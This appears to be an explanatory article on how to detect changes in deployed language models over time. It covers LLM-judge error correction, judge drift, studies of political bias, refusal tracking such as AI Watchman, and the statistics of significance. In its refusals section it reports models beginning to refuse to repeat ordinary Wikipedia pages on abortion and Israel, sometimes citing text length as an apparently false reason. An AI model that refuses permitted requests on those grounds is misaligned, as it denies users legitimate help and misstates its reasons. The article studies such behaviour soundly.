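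Anthropic measured models' political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as a request to defend a Democratic health policy paired with a request to defend a Republican one. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Like semantic entropy, the score would stay the same if an update made a model favour the right as much as it had favoured the left.

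Anthropic points out that human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time, so the model graders were more consistent than people. This doesn't show that they were more accurate, because graders can also agree by making the same mistake. The post doesn't report how often the model graders agreed with the human ones.

OpenAI's five kinds of bias match the fields in the rubric above fairly closely. "Personal political expression" concerns direction, "political refusals" concern refusal, and "user invalidation" and "user escalation" are largely matters of tone. The rubric doesn't cover "asymmetric coverage", which means leaving out or playing down a legitimate viewpoint. OpenAI reports scores by kind as well as overall, and a monitor needs the separate scores because more refusals and fewer opinions could cancel out in the total. Even the reference answers that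 OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a score of 0.1 has no clear meaning unless it is compared with another score from the same judge and rubric.

### How a judge's errors distort the counts

Two numbers describe a judge's errors on one label. *Sensitivity* is how often the judge labels an answer as taking a position when the answer does take it. *Specificity* is how often the judge labels an answer as not taking the position when the answer doesn't take it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a sample of answers that people have also labelled.

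Suppose both are 90%, and the true share of answers opposing the charge rises from 10% in January to 40% in June. Of 100 January answers, 10 oppose the charge, and the judge finds 9 of them. It also mislabels 9 of the other 90, so it reports 18. In June it finds 36 of the 40 and mislabels 6 of the other 60, so it reports 42. In general,

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

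The judge's labels show a rise from 18% to 42%, or 24 points, but the true rise is 30 points. The January figure is nearly double the true one because few answers took a position that month, so even a small error rate among the rest produced many false labels.

Subtracting one date's formula from the other's gives

reported change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is 30 × 0.8 = 24 here. If the true change is zero, the expected reported change is zero as well. So a judge whose error rates are the same on both dates makes real changes look smaller but doesn't invent any.

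The observer can also solve for the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This turns 18% back into 10% and 42% back into 40%. But the error rates are estimates too. If people identify 50 answers that oppose the charge and the judge labels 45 of them correctly, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. A confidence interval for the corrected share has to allow for both this uncertainty and the limited number of runs.

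The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the dates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one shared correction to two models without justification. Suppose 40% of answers oppose the charge on both dates, but the opposing answers in June are worded more politely, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. The reported share falls from 42% to 34%, and applying January's correction to June gives 30%. The observer would report a ten-point fall in opposition when only the wording had changed. To prevent this, the observer should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each date, using a sample of that date's answers labelled by people.

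### Judging the same answer twice

Judges are language models, so their output also varies from run to run. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge the same texts three times with the same prompt. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Raw percentages can mislead because two raters who label texts at random would agree about 90% of the time if each gave the same label to 95% of the texts.

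When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3, against a common threshold of 0.8 for good agreement. When they chose the better of two conversations, alpha fell to between 0.27 and 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found unstable ratings when 12 judge models rated single answers ten times each, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

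Turning off random sampling makes a judge more repeatable but not more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the summary labels with people's labels, using the average of sensitivity and specificity. Qwen 3 scored 79.4% in a typical single run, 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% when they took the majority label from three runs. The other two judges scored lower but followed the same pattern. With a judge that scores 79.4%, a true rise of 30 points would appear as about 18 points. With Llama 3.1, which scored 59.1%, it would appear as between 5 and 6. Labelling political advice is a different task, but these figures are a reason to measure a judge's accuracy before using it.

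Repeated votes are most valuable for the baseline, because nobody can collect more January answers. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 votes matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. To measure a judge's inconsistency, the observer has to resubmit the same saved answer. Caraus and colleagues report the spread of a judge's scores over repeated judgements, but they describe these in one place as judgements of the same answer and in another as evaluations of the same question. If the answers differed, the spread includes variation in the answers as well as in the judge.

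Small changes in the wording of the judge's instructions can greatly change its labels. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took established judge prompts and wrote four paraphrases of each. For example, one prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and a variant asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models applied the prompts to 12 datasets at a temperature close to 0. The embeddings of the paraphrases had similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, yet chance-corrected agreement between the resulting labels ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, compared with 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated unchanged.

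Some of the disagreement may be legitimate. When people were asked whether the paraphrases set the same task, they rated them 76 out of 100 on average, and "understandable" is arguably a lower standard than "easy to comprehend". But people who worked from the same paraphrased instructions agreed with each other much better, at 0.80 on the same measure (though only 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha). Sampling can reduce agreement as much as rephrasing does. With one fixed prompt, raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered agreement from 0.89 to 0.39.

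Agreement also depended on the task, averaging 0.69 when the judge checked whether supplied evidence supported an answer and 0.28 when it gave an overall rating for an open-ended response. This favours narrow fields such as "does the answer state a condition?" over general ones such as "how supportive is the answer?". The average was 0.39 for judging how much content two texts share, the task closest to comparing a January answer with a June one.

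Subasic and colleagues recommend combining the verdicts from all five prompts. Accepting a verdict only when more than half the prompts agreed gave the best match with human scores on three datasets. On one, the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a simple average. However, outside yes-or-no tasks, about 41% of cases had no such majority, and the improvement seems to come largely from leaving them out. When the researchers used the average for those cases instead, the combined method beat the simple average on only one of the three datasets. A monitor shouldn't discard undecided answers, because they may be the hedged or conditional ones whose share has changed, but it can count them under a separate label.

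An observer can't compare labels from before and after a change to the judge or to the rubric's wording, even if the new wording is better.

### When the judge changes

Judges are often hosted models, so their providers update them too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the effect of updates by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 may have been slightly stricter than Gemma 3, but the evidence was inconclusive.

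After the third update, to Mistral-Small 3.2, the judge gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although version 3.1 had used more of the scale. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading them would not have noticed the problem. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and when reviewing program code, the same version still distinguished good code from bad. A judge that passes a test on one subject therefore needs another test before it labels answers on a different subject, such as road charges.

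Zhang and Yang distinguish three faults that can appear when the judge changes, each with a different remedy. If every score has moved by a similar amount, the observer can adjust for it. If the new judge ranks the proposals differently, adjusting the old scores won't reproduce the new ones, so the observer has to score everything again. If the new judge gives nearly every proposal the same score, the observer shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang propose diagnosing the fault with about 200 calls on proposals of known quality, although they set the thresholds after seeing some of the data.

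When comparing answers from two dates, rescoring all of them is simple enough to be the standard response to any change of judge. The January answers are saved text, so the new judge can label them in the same shuffled batch as the June answers. Suppose the old judge labelled 18% of the January answers as opposed to the charge, and the new judge labels 25% of the same answers that way. The seven-point difference comes from the change of judge, but comparing the new judge's June figure with the old 18% would wrongly attribute it to the model under study.

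An observer can prevent most such changes by running an open model as the judge on a private machine and keeping its weights, prompt and settings fixed. With a hosted judge, a fixed version name helps but doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, so the observer also needs a way to detect unannounced changes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) sets aside human-labelled items and has the current judge score one at regular intervals. These items never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. Li tests for a shift with a series of bets, much as Richter and colleagues do for toxicity, so frequent checks don't raise the false alarm rate.

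When Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 trials. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case because it also made the system under study appear to get worse, but the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 trials. A conventional test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li acknowledges that the method can miss a real change in the system if the judge changes at about the same time, because it attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms sound within a set interval.

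A judge could label every fixed January item correctly and still misread opposition that is phrased more politely in June, so people need to label some June answers as well. The observer can also edit saved answers to test whether the judge's labels depend on meaning. The direction label should stay the same when only the layout changes, and it should reverse when "not" is added to the recommendation.

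Using several judges from different companies helps find doubtful cases. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini chose the same winner on 76% of Yagubyan's questions, and a person could have reviewed the other 24%. But agreement between judges can't replace human labels, because they may all misread an unusual phrase in the same way.

### Where people disagree as well

Some judges disagree because they define a position differently, not because one has misread the answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes two such cases from a test in which GPT-5 and Claude graded the same 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one only said that the issue was complex and that people held different views, without doing what the user had asked. It also sometimes passed pairs in which both sides received help but one got better evidence and a clearer argument. Claude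 marked these pairs as uneven. Either grader could be right, depending on whether even-handedness means being polite to both sides or arguing equally well for both.

People also disagree about omissions. Suppose the January and June answers both recommend the charge, but only the January answers mention that low earners would pay most. A councillor who wants a yes or a no has received the same advice, but one who cares mainly about poorer residents might now vote differently. OpenAI would count the omission as asymmetric coverage if the missing viewpoint is legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side only. A commentary carried by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objects to treating all one-sided answers as biased, arguing that nobody needs both sides of flat-earth theory. OpenAI's definition excludes that example, but somebody still has to decide which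 viewpoints are legitimate.

Whether a monitor reports a change can depend on how it counts hedged and conditional answers. Suppose that 35 of 50 January answers support the charge outright and 15 oppose it. In June, 20 support it outright, 15 support it "once the buses improve", and 15 oppose it. If conditional support counts as support, the total is 35 on both dates and the monitor reports no change. If it doesn't, support has fallen from 70% to 40%. The conditional answers give the same advice as outright support for a city whose buses are already good, but they advise a city with poor buses to wait.

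If the observer records conditions in a separate field, they can publish both counts and let readers use the one that fits their purpose. The same approach works for "probably" and for missing warnings. Two people should label the human sample independently, and the observer should report how often they disagreed before settling on a final label. The correction for judge error assumes that every answer has a true label. If careful readers split evenly over whether an answer supports the charge, whether the judge's label counts as wrong depends only on which reader the observer chose to follow.

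## What has repeated questioning of deployed models shown?

Researchers who asked deployed models the same questions over weeks or months have found real changes, such as models starting to refuse questions they used to answer. Other changes they reported came largely from how they scored the answers, or were based on only one run per prompt.

### GPT-4's apparent decline in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website that checks answers automatically, and submitted each answer exactly as the model wrote it. LeetCode accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* mentions some headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting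 dumber.

The June version had begun to put a row of three quote marks before and after each program, which makes a chat window display the text as code. LeetCode read the marks as part of the program and rejected it. Chen and colleagues also report the results after removing everything that wasn't code:

| Version | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing other text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
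| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4 wrote working programs for 26 of the 50 problems in March and 35 in June. An answer passed only if the program worked and no other text surrounded it, so 30 of the 35 working programs from June failed. Because the score combined correctness with formatting, the change in formatting looked like a loss of programming ability.

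Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this objection in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, responding to an early version of the paper that didn't include the corrected scores. They distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt), and they found no evidence that capability had declined. But GPT-4's behaviour had changed. The prompt asked for "the code only", and software that ran the answers directly would have broken in June. Separate scores for whether the program works and whether the answer contains only code would have shown both facts.

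The choice of test questions caused a similar dispute about arithmetic. The early version of the paper tested whether models could identify prime numbers, using 500 numbers that were all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite", a switch that looks like a collapse in accuracy when every number tested is prime.

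Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50% in March, so the two accounts conflict. This may be because the tests used different composites. Normal Tech left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March model may have recognised composites with small factors and guessed on the rest.

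The paper's survey of opinions is stronger evidence, because Chen and colleagues also measured how much an unchanged model's answers vary. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of the 1,506 multiple-choice opinion poll questions in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed between the versions. When the researchers ran the March version twice, 2.8% of its opinions changed, compared with 7.0% for the June version. Ordinary variation between runs therefore accounts for only a small part of the 27%.

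### Refusals on Israel and abortion

A survey of two versions can't show when a model starts refusing a subject or whether it later stops. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to track these changes. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages, up to ten per topic, and fixed the version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

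About every two weeks, AI Watchman sends each page once to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek, with the instruction "repeat after me". It also submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text. A program labels an answer as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase from that model's list, such as "I can't repeat". The researchers compiled each list by reading the model's first round of answers.

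The phrase list has the same weakness as the LeetCode score, because a model can change how it refuses. GPT-5 needed an almost entirely new list. The program also misses answers that avoid the request without saying so. For example, DeepSeek was asked to repeat a text about Taiwan and instead wrote that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. The program counted refusals on 1.2% of pages for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but Dai and colleagues note that newer models increasingly decline less explicitly, so the true gap may be smaller.

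A model may also refuse to repeat a page without refusing to discuss its subject. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, even after the researchers had shortened the text and tried again. But it repeated hundreds of longer pages, so length may not be the real reason.

Two changes stood out in 2025. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% on 18 August to 60% on 1 September, during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza. A topic has at most ten pages, so the rise represents at most four more refusals. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20% in the week of 2 September, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication. The rise came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's rate on abortion reached 30% about a week later.

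Dai and colleagues knew that one run per page was weak evidence, so they sent four of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Page | Label in the regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (unrelated control) | Not refused | 0 |

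A single run can misrepresent how a model usually responds. In the repeated runs, GPT-4.1 refused the page on anti-abortion movements three times out of four, but every regular round had recorded it as answered. For the page on abortion, the repeats make a real change likely. If GPT-4.1 had refused that page 88% of the time all summer, the chance of it answering in two consecutive earlier rounds would have been only 1.4%. But nobody ran the pages 100 times in July, so the earlier refusal rates are unknown. The repeats tested only GPT-4.1, so they don't show whether GPT-5 changed.

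The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, but they say that nondeterminism or other system updates could also explain the patterns they found. Writing in August 2026, Metaxa and Engler, one of whom worked on AI Watchman, were more cautious about Israel, saying that GPT-4.1's refusals "may have" increased substantially. They add that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their earlier level a week later, which either a brief policy change or two chance refusals could explain.

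Cost explains much of the reliance on single runs. One round with GPT-5 cost $150 to $210, so running every page 100 times would cost $15,000 to $21,000 per round.

### Elections and political values

Cen and colleagues collected answers from twelve models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024, at a total cost of over $33,000. They wrote 573 questions about the US presidential election and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front, which made 12,606 prompts. Some questions, such as how the election process works, should have had stable answers, while others depended on events. Only four of the twelve models could search the web.

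To find changes, the researchers converted each answer to an embedding and measured its distance from the average embedding of all the model's answers to that prompt. Several models shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September or 2 October. The October shift occurred because OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" from a May version to an August version, but the September shifts remain unexplained.

At least one of these shifts was mostly a change in wording. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically said it was not possible to predict how men and women would vote. Afterwards, it apologised and said it could not predict this. It declined both times, and Cen and colleagues call the two answers semantically similar. The same change in wording, repeated over many questions, was enough to produce a statistically significant shift in the embeddings.

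The measure can also hide a change. If a model gives one answer for the first half of the period and another for the second, the average embedding lies halfway between them, so both answers are equally far from it and the graph stays flat. A complete reversal on 17 September, the midpoint of the study, could have left no visible step. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline from July would avoid this.

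A questionnaire with fixed options measures position more directly. In *"Turning right"?*, Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025) gave several versions of ChatGPT an adapted form of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on a political map. They collected over 3,000 completed tests. According to Euronews (2025), the models stayed in the libertarian-left part of the map, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved significantly to the right. Gizmodo reports that GPT-3.5 moved further than GPT-4.

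The shift is unlikely to be due to chance, given thousands of tests, but the tests repeat the same 62 questions, so they reveal little about other political subjects. Forced-choice questions can also misrepresent what a model tells its users. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites research in which models' positions changed once they could answer freely. PsyPost quotes the researchers' warning that it is hard to isolate all the outside influences that may have caused the shift.

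*Changing Tunes* found a similar drift in newer models. It followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks with 200 questions on 12 political topics. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. The models also hedged more over time, which might explain part of the movement. If a model that leans left on a question starts to hedge, its score moves right, towards the centre, even though it has not adopted a right-wing position.

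Vasilyev's study has the clearest measure of ordinary variation. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). Scores from two runs on the same day differed on average by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini chatbots and by 0.55 points for Mistral's.

Runs on consecutive days differed by another 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this extra difference mainly to the order of the 40 actions, which he shuffled each day but kept the same for both of that day's runs, rather than to overnight drift. A single day's news could hardly alter the judgement of events from years ago. Over the following 24 days, the difference grew by 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral's, so reordering the list in the prompt altered the answers about as much as several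 weeks of waiting.

### How large a difference counts as a change?

Suppose a model refuses a prompt in 2 of 20 runs in January and 8 of 20 in June. The refusal rate has apparently quadrupled, from 10% to 40%. *Fisher's exact test* is a permutation test for comparing counts like these.

The 40 answers included 10 refusals, which could be distributed among the answers in 847,660,528 ways. In 27,478,256 of these, or 3.2%, at least eight refusals fall in June. The same number have at least eight in January, so the two-sided p-value is 0.065. At the usual 5% level, the observer can't rule out chance.

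With more runs at the same rates, the evidence becomes much stronger:

| Runs on each date | Refusals in January | Refusals in June | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 3 | 12 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 0.000001 |

The same test shows why AI Watchman's regular rounds provide only weak evidence of change by themselves. If the abortion category has ten pages, a rise from none to two refusals has a p-value of 0.47. A rise from two to six, the largest possible for the Israel topic, has a p-value of 0.17.

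Anyone monitoring many topics also has to allow for coincidences. Testing 421 topics at the 5% level would produce about 421 × 0.05 = 21 false alarms even if no model had changed, though the number could be lower because Fisher's test is conservative when refusals are rare. A journalist who searched that week's news for an explanation of the most striking false alarm would probably find an event that seemed to fit.

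The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. For 421 topics, the p-value must then be below 0.00012. A rise from 10% to 40% meets this threshold with 100 runs on each date but not with 50. Benjamini and Hochberg's less strict method limits the expected share of false alarms among the topics reported. The observer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05/421. If that is the 20th, the observer reports the first 20 topics and should expect about one of them to be a false alarm.

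An observer can also use single runs to choose suspicious topics and then test only those with 100 fresh runs, as Dai and colleagues did. The first runs mustn't count towards the final result, because the observer chose the topics for their extreme values in those runs. The observer also has to collect enough baseline runs for comparison before knowing which topics will look suspicious.

A statistically significant change can be too small to matter. With 10,000 runs on each date, a rise in refusals from 10% to 11% would be significant at the 5% level, though few users would notice it. The observer should decide beforehand how large a change would be worth reporting. The observer also has to rule out labelling errors by the program or model judge, since Fisher's test doesn't account for them.

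### Answers that are not independent

Fisher's test treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence. If an observer sends ten pages about Israel to a model ten times each, the test counts 100 answers. But if the model always refuses some pages and never refuses others, the nine extra runs of each page add no evidence about the topic, and the 100 answers should count as only ten.

Usually the answers to one page agree partly. If *m* is the number of runs per page and *r* is the correlation between two answers to the same page, *N* answers are worth about

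*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With 100 answers, ten runs per page and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 18. The 100-run experiments suggest a very high correlation, since GPT-4.1 refused one page every time and another page never.

The number of useful observations depends on the claim being tested. To show only that GPT-4.1 now refuses the page "Abortion" more often, 100 runs of that page count as 100 useful observations, as long as they don't share a session or a badly configured server. A claim about abortion as a subject requires many pages, and the observer should calculate the change for each page and test those changes. For example, suppose four pages on Israel switched from answered to refused and none switched back. If switches in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way with probability 2/16, or 0.125.

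Repeating a question daily at temperature 0 creates the same problem. Cen and colleagues report that the daily answers they collected were highly correlated and sometimes identical, and warn readers not to treat the bars on their graphs as confidence intervals. In Vasilyev's data, the two runs from one day share a list order, so they are more alike than two runs from different days.

Pairwise comparisons exaggerate the amount of evidence even more if a test treats them as independent. Ten January answers and ten June answers make 100 pairs across the dates, but each answer appears in ten of them, so one unusual June answer can lower the similarity of ten pairs. A permutation test avoids this problem as long as it shuffles whole answers, not pairs.

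### Gains and losses that cancel out

An average over many questions can barely change even when the individual answers change a lot. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times each at temperature 0.7. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

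He then looked for changes in single questions with the *Reliable Change Index*, which psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved:

index = (new share correct − old share correct) / *S*

where *S* is the typical error in such a difference, estimated from how well random halves of the ten answers agree. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

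| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Improved | 321 (34%) | 306 (47%) |
| Deteriorated | 270 (28%) | 254 (39%) |
| Net gain | 51 | 52 |

The percentages depend on which questions are counted. Cacioli removed questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, which left less than half of the questions for Llama and a third for Qwen. Across all 2,000 questions, 79% showed no reliable change for Llama and 72% for Qwen. The changes were concentrated in questions where the models' answers already varied.

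Cacioli's rule is very lenient for some questions, although he considers it conservative. He used one value of *S* for every question in a pair, and this value is small because results on most questions hardly vary. A difference of two correct answers in ten was therefore enough to count as reliable. But if an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two about half the time, so many of the Llama changes could be due to chance. The paper's counts of changed questions for Llama are also inconsistent, with 591 in the table above and 426 elsewhere.

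The Qwen result is more reliable because the changes were so large. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was nine answers in ten, which chance would almost never produce. Cacioli found that the 254 deteriorations were within the range he got by randomly swapping the version labels, but this check seems to test whether losses outnumbered gains rather than whether the questions changed. The upper limit he reports, 299, is about what would result if 560 changed questions kept the size of their changes and only the direction was random.

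Whether a user saw better or worse answers would have depended on the subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but improved in the other three subjects, and Qwen 3 got worse only at law. Changes in political answers could also cancel out. If a model's answers became more favourable to road charges and less favourable to rent control, its average position on a left–right scale might not move.

Cacioli also compared the Llama versions using a single answer per question at temperature 0. This comparison missed 42% of the changes that the index found, and 25% of the changes it reported were not reliable by the index's criteria. These percentages are rough because the index is lenient, but they agree with AI Watchman's findings on single runs.

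### What caused the change?

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, the observer can try to narrow down the cause. Three checks are available to outsiders, and each excludes only some causes:

| Check | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed control prompt on another subject gives the same results as before | A general rise in refusals, or a fault in the observer's own software | Retraining or a filter that affects only the subject in question |
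| The change appears in a dated version of the model | A switch to a newer version under the same name | New filters, system prompts, hardware or serving software |
| The change appears without web search | Changes in the web pages that the model finds | Any change inside the service |

A control prompt is useful only if its result could have changed. GPT-4.1 never refused "Skilled worker" in 100 runs, which shows that it was not refusing everything. But if OpenAI had made the model slightly more cautious about all sensitive subjects, the model would probably still have accepted this page every time. A better control would be a page on an unrelated subject that the model already refuses in perhaps 30% of runs.

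Comparing several systems can rule out more causes. Refusals on Israel rose for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5 or the moderation endpoint, so an update to the endpoint can't explain the rise. Changes to the Wikipedia pages can't explain it either, because their text was fixed. The rise could still be due to new weights, new instructions, a filter specific to GPT-4.1, or chance.

The cause of the shift of 3 September 2024 is still unknown, though the checks narrow the possibilities. The shift appeared in models that couldn't search the web, so new web pages did not cause it. It also appeared in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Cen and colleagues requested by a dated version name, so a switch to a newer version is unlikely. Several Claude and GPT models shifted on the same day, although rival companies make them, which suggests a cause on the researchers' side. The researchers replaced the Perplexity model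 in their study at about that time, so they may have been editing their software. But answers about election procedures hardly changed, and a general fault would probably have affected those too.

A control question can show that the service itself has changed. Every day, Vasilyev asked the Claude chatbots for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026, and its scores for the presidents' actions changed on exactly those days. On those days he was evidently reaching a different configuration under the same name. The answers don't show whether it was another model or the same model with a different system prompt.

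He found two other changes, for which the evidence is less direct. Mistral's answers changed mid-month, at the same time as its chat interface, and stayed different. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The timing suggests a connection with the release, but no control question confirms it.

These checks also require the older system to be available. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations collected from Grok 3 in February with the same conversations repeated with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and to the first message pressing it to answer. When pressed again, it answered liberal users far more often than others. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can add a control prompt or collect more runs to find out why.
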